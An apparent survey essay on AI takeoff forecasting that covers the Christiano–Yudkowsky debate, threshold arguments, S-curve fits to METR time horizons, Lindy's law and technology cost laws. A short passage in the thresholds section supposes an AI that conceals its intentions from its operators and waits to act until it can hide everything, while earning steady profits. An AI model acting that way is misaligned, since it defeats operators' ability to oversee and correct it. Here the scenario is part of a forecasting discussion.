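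*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the use of "slow" to mean smooth, and tentatively suggests that smooth takeoffs take less calendar time on average than abrupt ones. One reason to think so is that in a smooth takeoff, useful AI systems can start helping to build better ones earlier.

Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to claim that a slow takeoff means earlier impact. The impact comes earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too. Their forecast could therefore put the large effects further from 2021. The continuity view predicts faster near-term change only if both sides assume similar dates for superintelligence.

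A smooth process can speed up sharply. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, while AI systems start at 1 unit and double their contribution every year. The total rises by 1% in the first year, 7% in the fourth and 39% in the seventh, when AI overtakes the humans. If AI's contribution doubled every week instead, the same increase would take seven weeks. Christiano expected the doubling time at the crossover to be about a year, because progress at that point should be similar to progress just before it. His forecast of a manageable pace depends on this doubling time as well as on progress being smooth.

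The two men struggled to find a bet that would settle their disagreement, though they later gave different odds on AI's success at the mathematics olympiad. Yudkowsky also expected most measurable trends to continue in the short run, so years of steady progress are only weak evidence against his view.

### Thin investment, secrets and inattentive markets

Christiano's argument should be least reliable in fields where few people are working, and Go was one of them. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject a week after their first chat, and Christiano tried to measure the jump in Elo points, a rating based on game results. He thought Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was rated about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which at that rate was 16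 years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra computing power and inflated ratings, his best guess was that AlphaZero was ten years ahead of the trend, up from five or six earlier in the conversation.

Christiano attributed this to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the pace. On this account, investment makes progress smooth only if the investment itself grows gradually. He accepted that condition and said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

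A small group might also know something valuable that others have missed, which the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's forecast rules out secrets about how to build AGI, because it implies nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before others had spent $100 million on it. He thought major advances often came from areas where too few groups were working for their efforts to overlap. Even the chip industry, with billions of dollars of competing investment, had a clear leader in the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

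In the chat the day before, Christiano had said that once companies are investing hundreds of billions, pulling ahead is hard, though still possible. He regarded the atomic bomb as close to the limit of what was plausible, and noted that it came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. His confidence in competition led him to misjudge Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He predicted that competitors would erode its large markup and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the world's most valuable company. Its lasting commercial lead suggests that rivals can take a long time to match even a very profitable product, though such a lead is not a jump in capability.

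Yudkowsky also doubted that investors notice opportunities in time. Financial markets have many more participants than AI research and are easier to join. Yet he said they had reacted late to Covid-19, and that prices were now swinging sharply over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier. Christiano replied that the wider market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings in assets closer to Evergrande. Neither figure measures how long AI investors would overlook a valuable method, or how far a group that had found it could get before they noticed.

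### The Wright brothers

One exchange between Yudkowsky, Christiano and colleagues was about the Wright brothers' Flyer, which made the first powered aeroplane flight near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in December 1903. Yudkowsky said the brothers had built earlier prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly," he wrote. The brothers had already flown gliders, so the size of the jump depends on whether those count. Yudkowsky thought people in 1903 could not have predicted the Flyer by studying trends in travel, even if historians could fit it into a trend afterwards.

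Christiano replied that the Flyer had to get much better before it mattered. He thought this was closely connected to why so few people had been working on flight. As aircraft improved and became useful, more people would work on them, and aviation would look more like an industry with steady progress.

Christiano expects continuity in measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, which the Flyer didn't suddenly change. He doesn't expect it in measures that almost nobody is working on, such as the height a machine can fly. As Cotra reads the two positions, Christiano thinks AI has already had its Kitty Hawk moment, perhaps with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and is now in the equivalent of the long period of investment and improvement that followed the first flight. Yudkowsky thinks that moment is still to come, and that everything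 so far corresponds to the history of travel before 1903.

Rob Bensinger, who also took part, objected that how weak a prototype is depends on the technology's physical properties. The early aeroplane was weak because of the properties of engines, wings and air, and we can infer little from these about how capable the first AGI will be.

The two technologies also differ in how quickly they can grow. Aircraft makers needed new engines, airframes and factories to get from the Flyer to a useful airliner. Yudkowsky had argued in the first chat that once someone has a working artificial mind, they can make it 100 times larger by adding 100 times as many processors. If a neglected method turned out to work, its inventors might be able to run it on computers the rest of the industry had already paid for. Heavy investment in today's methods would then have made the jump larger.

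## The case that a break is coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expect AI to cross thresholds beyond which a small improvement has enormous effects. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that METR's time horizon has followed a roughly exponential curve for several years, but doubt that this makes the results of further progress gradual or predictable.

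### Smooth causes and sudden effects

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Adding a little uranium can move k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, without changing the physics of any single collision. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used k values of 0.999 and 1.001. The table starts with a million neutrons for each value.

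| Generations | Neutrons if k = 0.999 | Neutrons if k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 million | 1.11 million |
| 1,000 | 0.37 million | 2.72 million |
| 10,000 | 45 | 22 billion |

This is a change in rate, not a jump. When k passes 1, the number of neutrons stops shrinking and starts growing, very slowly at first. Its growth per second depends on how long each generation of neutrons lasts.

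A chain reaction also gives some warning. Below the threshold, each neutron starts a chain that contains 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, counting itself. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team measured the rising neutron count as they stacked the first reactor in a Chicago squash court, and used it to predict when the reactor would become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky pointed out that an almost critical pile had existed an hour earlier, but that such piles produced little net power. They were still useful as a warning, because Fermi knew from theory what to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have no such theory and so can't tell how close a threshold is.

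In some of Yudkowsky's other examples, a small difference can greatly change how the world responds. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods. An AI system that wanted to act against its operators would have reason to wait if it expected to hide only 95% of what it was doing, and reason to act if it was certain of hiding everything. Yudkowsky also noted that the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not require an attack a tenth as large the year before.

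*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the general reply that if a new technology suddenly became very important, some broader measure that people already cared about, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump as well. AI Impacts, the AI forecasting research group that published it, finds that large jumps in such measures are rare. Christiano reasoned similarly about AlphaFold 2. He guessed that its value was fairly small, and said he would be surprised only by a project that produced far more value than it cost.

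This reply works well for products but poorly for the AI that hides its intentions. Such a system might earn steady profits until the day it acted, so its income would not reveal the threshold. Even then, the sudden change would be in its behaviour, while its ability to hide its intentions might have improved smoothly.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The human brain is three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, and human ancestors acquired these differences gradually. Yet only humans have been to the moon. Natural selection favoured brains good at chipping flint and outwitting other people, and those brains can also design nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky infers that a modest addition to a chimpanzee-like design can bring many abilities at once.

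AI developers can enlarge their systems much faster than evolution could enlarge brains. Yudkowsky and Soares note that language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. At that pace, models quadruple in size every nine or ten months, so they had already quadrupled about five times by 2023. They became much more useful without opening a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees, so size alone is probably not what matters. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this and say the missing piece might be long-term memory, a new architecture or something nobody has thought of.

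Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at physics, and natural selection doesn't favor a trait because it would help distant descendants. A trait that isn't being optimized can change very quickly. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so he expects it to improve much more steadily.

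Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defended this view with an analogy in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Suppose a physics student takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very fast because of their years of physics. A graph of their algebra ability would show a sudden leap, even though their physics ability had no such leap. The student started algebra late because they had been trying to learn physics, not because they had overlooked algebra.

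The post itself, Ngo (2020), *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who found Christiano's answer plausible but far from conclusive. He considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gave very rough probabilities that each was the most important:

- Evolution did not directly select for culture in those animals (45%).
- Culture is not very useful to animals whose other mental skills are weaker than ours (40%).
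- Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire (15%).

Only the first of these favours Christiano. Under the other two, an ability can become valuable or attainable quite suddenly once the skills it depends on are in place, even if someone has been trying to develop it. Ngo's example is the accuracy of copying. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through 1/(1 − p) people on average before someone gets it wrong. The formula, the same as for neutrons, gives 10 people at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, as catching a fish is easier than building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might rise smoothly even if each one crosses its own threshold. Ngo agreed that this was a good point.

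Ngo also gave only a 30% probability that AI researchers would always pursue simple, powerful improvements. For example, researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Shah replied that this wasn't the relevant comparison, because even researchers as clumsy as evolution would still judge their systems by how useful they were.

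Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not that it would develop smoothly. This seems right, and the comparison with apes is evidence that a jump in ability is possible, though weaker evidence that one is likely. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to superior individual brains. If so, today's models have already had much of the benefit, because they learn from text that contains thousands of years of human culture. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that because AI has had some knowledge of language and science from the start, these may not act as thresholds for it.

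### Horses, cars and aircraft

A forecast can also fail because it follows the wrong technology. The essayist Gwern made this argument about horses, which people have bred for speed for thousands of years because wars and fortunes depended on it. Quarter horses now reach about 55 miles an hour, close to a cheetah's top speed. But anyone who forecast the future of war or transport from steady improvements in horses would have missed cars and aircraft.

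The role of horses in the economy looked very secure before 1900. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, they had stayed central to the English and later the American economy through 600 years of economic change. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%.

Christiano agreed that faster-improving methods often overtake slower ones, but pointed out that they usually start off worse, just as there were many bad cars before there were good ones. Suppose an old method improves by 2% a year, while a new one starts at a tenth of its level and improves by 30% a year. The new method overtakes the old one in the tenth year, and the best available performance then improves by 30% a year instead of 2%.

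| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| New method | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.38 | 5.12 | 19.0 |

The new method takes the lead about halfway through the tenth year. At that point the rate of improvement changes, but the best available performance does not jump. A forecast based only on the old method would be wrong by a factor of almost 13 at year 20, but someone who had followed both methods could have predicted the crossing years in advance.

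In practice, it can be hard to know which of many poor alternatives to follow. A weak method also attracts little money, so it may improve much faster once people notice its promise and start investing. This makes the change in trend sharper and shortens the warning. A jump would occur only if the new method were far ahead of the old one when it first appeared. Christiano accepted that this sometimes happens, for instance when a technology has a very large fixed cost and nobody can build a small version. A company could also develop a method in secret until it was well ahead, in which case only outsiders would see a jump.

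### Searching among separate designs

Evolution and the training of neural networks both make small changes to something that already functions. Each organism in a line of descent has to survive, and each adjustment to a network is meant to reduce its errors. Human invention often works differently. Nobody arrived at the aeroplane by modifying carriages, or at the atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT. If AGI requires a design that is similarly separate from today's, improving today's systems step by step may never lead to it.

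However, a large difference in design need not mean a large difference in performance. A new design often begins as a poor prototype, and people start using it once it is slightly better than the old one. Progress can also be smooth without a continuous path between designs, as long as it comes from many separate improvements. In one public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, programmers used 21 innovations to cut the training time by a factor of 15.

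The evidence from AI is mixed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a major invention in 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that researchers can draw graphs on which it is only a modest improvement over its rivals, but they add that it made AI far more useful. Machine translation is a better example of a break. Neural networks began to replace complex hand-built translation systems in 2014 and surpassed them within a few years.

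A field can also be crowded as a whole but nearly empty where the breakthrough happens. Yudkowsky noted that companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computing power was building a similar system. This is a problem for Christiano's view that crowded fields progress smoothly, because AlphaGo's field was crowded if we count all software but not if we count only Go programs. If we can choose the boundary after the event, no surprise will count against his view. A fair test would have to set the boundary beforehand, or measure how much of all progress comes from surprises of this kind.

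Intelligence might also depend on one simple idea, which would bring huge gains when someone found it. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and that such inventions have rarely caused large jumps.

The best argument for a jump in ability is that a new design could draw on computing power that already exists. Ngo asked whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are complements, a late discovery has a larger effect than an early one because more computing power is available to use it.

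For example, suppose ability grows with the cube root of computing power until a new method makes it grow with the square root. With 64 units of computing power, the new method raises ability from 4 to 8. With a million units, it raises ability from 100 to 1,000. If computing power had been quadrupling every year, the early discovery would be a discontinuity equal to a year and a half of progress at the old rate, and the late one would equal five years.

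But in this example a researcher with 64 units could already see that the new method was twice as good. The larger jump requires everyone to miss this while computing power grows more than 15,000-fold. That becomes less likely as more people search, though the long neglect of neural networks shows that a whole field can overlook a promising approach. People could also miss the advantage if it didn't appear at small scale, or if it appeared only on tasks nobody was testing. Yudkowsky suggested in 2021 that the decisive technology might at first bring no big gain on existing tasks but much faster improvement on some less popular ones.

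### What a point on the line means

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a narrower claim that doesn't depend on a break. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but says it is hard to know what reaching a given point on the line will mean.

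Their example is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and it has fallen along a regular curve as models have grown. But nobody could have used that curve to predict how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess. Developers have to build the model and test it. Similarly, nobody knows which perplexity would correspond to the ability to kill everyone.

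This argument only supports expecting surprise. Chess ability might improve smoothly as perplexity falls, and people who didn't know how the two were related would still be unable to predict it. Better metrics also make the problem smaller. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled work, which is much closer to what people want to know, and the forecasts that Shah and colleagues cite show that researchers can predict some benchmark scores from computing power. However, even with a forecast of when AI will complete month-long software projects, we still don't know whether it could then run a laboratory or deceive its operators.

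The same ignorance makes it hard to say when a break will come, or to test the view that one is coming. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim events had proved him right without saying beforehand what he expected. Yudkowsky and Soares do not try to predict exact dates, and they say their main argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. They cite thresholds as a reason to act early, since there may be little time left once AI is slightly better than people at everything.

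### Forecasting from resources

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts that trends are often the more reliable guide for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks AI can't do at all, Erdil thinks forecasters should instead ask how difficult the task is and what resources it needs.

He gives several examples of forecasters who assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they already had. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, and deep learning proved them wrong. A few years later, economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, and then systems appeared that could write and draw. In 2016 the researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that did not include programming, mathematics,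 image generation or answering questions.

Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of it, or 4.6% of all work. If costs for that work fall by 15%, its productivity rises by about 18%, and the gain for the whole economy is about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model. But the 20% is based on what AI could do when the estimate was made, and he expects most of the gains to come from tasks outside it.

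His alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that certain resources are enough for any mental task a person can do:

- The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ basic operations a second.
- A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning takes about 10²⁴ operations.
- A person learns from the data of one lifetime.
- The brain's learning method takes up much less than 100 megabytes, a limit Erdil bases on the size of the genome, and evolution found it using far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

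Erdil thought AI developers could already match the first three for most tasks, but had not found a learning method as good as the brain's. He estimated that the computation used for AI so far was between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and that it would grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumed the amount needed to find the method was equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between the current total and 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 such factors, and the growth to 2030 covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true figure was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

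The result depends heavily on the range assumed for the answer. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁵, the 20% would become 30%. It is also unclear whether the operations developers use to train and run models count as a search for new learning methods, as evolution's did. The estimate is useful mainly as a reason not to treat human-level AI as remote just because current systems fail at a task.

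Erdil expects many sudden new abilities over the next decade, and cites models' sharp improvement in mathematics when developers let them reason for longer before answering. His calculation doesn't itself imply a jump, though, because he expects the first human-level systems to use a worse method than the brain's and more computing power, which developers can increase gradually. Ability might jump if developers suddenly found a method as good as the brain's.

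## The case that the curve will level off

People who expect steady progress and people who expect a sudden break both assume that AI will keep improving. Those who expect it to level off think that forecasters who extend a recent trend usually predict too much progress, because the data do not yet show the limits that will slow it.

### How air speed stopped rising

The air speed record rose for decades and then stopped. The table lists some of the official records for aircraft that take off under their own power.

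| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Supermarine S.6B | Propeller | 656 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12 | Jet | 3,331 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander counts three or four generations of technology in the airspeed record. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits and then moved to a better one, so the record is a series of S-curves. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, and the record rose by only 15% between 1931 and 1939. Jet engines avoided that problem, and by 1965 the record had more than quadrupled. It rose another 6% by 1976 and has not been broken since.

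From 1939 to 1976 the record grew by about 4% a year on average. Fifty more years at that rate would have brought it to about 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Heat is one reason this did not happen. At 3,500 km/h and high altitude, air that comes to rest against the aircraft reaches about 400°C, and at twice that speed it would be well over 1,500°C. But faster flight was still possible, and in 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h. Alexander thinks the record has stood because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop the next technology. An engineer who knew only the physics would therefore have set the ceiling too high.

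### Possible limits on AI

AI could also become too expensive to improve. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the yearly gain in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that goes from 90% to 95% gains only five points but makes half as many mistakes.

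In November 2026, however, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model the first section described, concluded that a shortage of computing power for experiments had not yet held this research back, though he still thinks it plausible that one will slow progress later (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

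Developers may also run short of suitable training data. Recent gains in coding and mathematics came largely from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Progress in judgment could therefore level off while coding ability kept rising.

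### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that AI progress might already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025.

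A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the fitted curve was between these two values at its inflection point in June, its ceiling was between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential. However, Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize this error, while METR fits its line on a logarithmic scale, where a 10% error counts equally for every model. On an ordinary scale, a 10% error is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon and 12 seconds for a two-minute one. After squaring, the first error counts 3,600 times as much as the second, so the newest models almost entirely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that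 the comparison is unfair.

They also built a second model with a reason for the slowdown. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size, data and ordinary training. "Reasoning" is the ability it gains from being trained to work through problems step by step, a kind of training that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

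Multiplying S-curves can produce a long stretch of what looks like exponential growth. Suppose two components each grow by 40% a year at first. Their product grows by 96% a year, because 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. When the first component flattens, growth drops to 40%, and when the second does, growth stops. Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. A new component could start the growth again, so their forecast depends on whether researchers find another advance as large as reasoning, a question they leave to others.

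In the fitted model, the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component would pass its own in June 2026. The model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues presented this as a plausible alternative but did not rule out continued exponential growth, which they also called plausible.

### What later measurements showed

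Data published before the paper came out already cast doubt on the first curve. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives it as 4 hours 50 minutes. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

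The newer figures are not strictly comparable with those Ge and colleagues used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January of that year, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at roughly five to six hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is about twice that ceiling, although the low end of its range is less than twice as high.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is more than ten times the S-curve's original ceiling.

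The second model's forecast was also too low. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The model's forecast should have fallen below METR's exponential after July, but the horizon measured in November was about twice what the old trend implied.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If only the newest figure were too high by that much, the true horizon would be about 17 hours, which is still far above the first curve's ceiling but close to the old trend, so the second model is harder to rule out. The doubling time is more reliable, because it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and it shows no slowdown.

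The original fit was fragile because only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point. As with early Covid-19 case counts, data from before that point reveal little about the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as one of its reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) found the same problem with home solar panels, where the estimates settled only when the data extended past the month of fastest adoption.

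### Every trend ends, but when?

Alexander's main example in his May 2026 reply to plateau forecasts was the paper by Ge and colleagues. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but this does not mean the flattening will begin just when someone analyses the data.

He gives two other examples of people who expected a trend to flatten too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency, repeatedly forecast that solar installations would stop accelerating, but they continued to grow.

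Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they do not show how often plateau forecasts are wrong. Someone who predicted in 1976 that the air speed record would stop rising would have been right. His better argument is that anyone who says AI will never reach some level should either model the causes, such as the growth of data centres and the pace of algorithmic improvement, or treat the trend as a mystery and accept whatever default follows.

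For the second case, he proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. The rule assumes we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. A trend that has lasted t years will end within the next s years only if we are in the last s/(t + s) of its lifetime, which has probability s/(t + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it would end within two years was therefore 2/9, or 22%.

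| Further years | 1 | 2 | 7 | 21 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the trend is still going | 88% | 78% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

He says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The formula gives so much weight to very long lifetimes that the mean is infinite.

The estimate depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. Dating it from the first reasoning models in late 2024 gives only about two years of history, and so a 50% chance that the trend will end within the next two. The rule also estimates the time until any change in the trend, including a speedup. It can fail badly, too. In 1976, 73 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, it would have given even odds that air speed records would keep rising until 2049.

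Lindy's law is therefore a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the causes. It implies that a plateau within two years has a substantial probability but is not the most likely outcome. It does not provide an estimate of how high the plateau would be.

### Capability and its effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep rising quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. Two of them made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal".

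Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If, to use invented figures, a new drug needs three years of discovery and seven years of trials, making discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 7.3. Even with instant discovery, the drug would still take seven years. AI's ability to find drugs could therefore rise steeply while the wait for patients shrinks much less.

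Kapoor and colleagues ask whether the seven years could be shortened by replacing some testing with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. If so, the benefits could suddenly start arriving faster because the rules changed, even if AI progress continued at the same pace.

Slow economic growth would therefore not show that AI capability had levelled off, nor would a rising time horizon show that the economy was about to accelerate. It can still be hard to tell whether an organization is slow to use AI or the AI is not good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. Faster adoption by institutions would not close the growing gap that Kapoor and colleagues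 see between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

### Forecasts that allow only one future

Fisher and Severini (2025), scholars of government at Georgetown University, make a broader historical criticism in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend largely on beliefs about how history and technology develop, and that technical experts have no special authority on those beliefs.

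One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, and he later extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence was more certain than how people would create it. Kurzweil went further and called this future our destiny.

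Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off but believes that a new one always takes over, producing a series of S-curves that together keep growth exponential. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also stacks S-curves but reaches the opposite conclusion. It fits the curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems since 1950, estimates that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024, and projects that it will fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental innovation. The data count AI systems but do not measure their capabilities. Still, the two forecasts differ mainly over whether another S-curve will follow, and neither the shape of past curves nor a law of history can settle that.

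Fisher and Severini's criticism is strongest against forecasters who claim certainty. They contrast Vinge and Kurzweil with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks a transformation is likely, but only if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Adams's failure is little reason to reject a forecast that extends METR's trend by a year and gives an error range. Their criticism also applies to anyone certain that AI progress will soon level off.

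They also point out that belief in a transformative technology can be self-reinforcing. If companies and governments expect AI to give a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first, they have a reason to race for it. The money they spend may then keep the trend going longer than it would otherwise.

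## How accurately past technology trends could be extended

Researchers have calculated how accurate forecasts would have been if they had mechanically extended past cost trends, with no knowledge of the engineering, for several dozen products from transistors to beer. A typical forecast ten years ahead would have been off by a factor of about one and a half.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now also use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. A $100 product that gets 10% cheaper each year costs $35 after ten years and $12 after twenty. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, its cost is a straight line sloping downwards.

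Wright's law relates a technology's cost to how many units have been made, instead of to time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright showed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as a factory made more of them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he was studying better manufacturing of a fixed design, not new designs. In its general form, the law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If that percentage is 20% and the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80 and the 4,000th costs $64.

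Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as cumulative output grows exponentially. If cumulative output doubles every three years and cost falls by 20% with each doubling, cost falls by about 7% a year. If growth then sped up so that output doubled every 18 months, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 14% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%. A government that subsidises a technology to make it cheaper is therefore relying on something like Wright's law. Anyone who uses Wright's law also has to forecast output, which can be as hard as forecasting cost.

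### Forecasting from every past year

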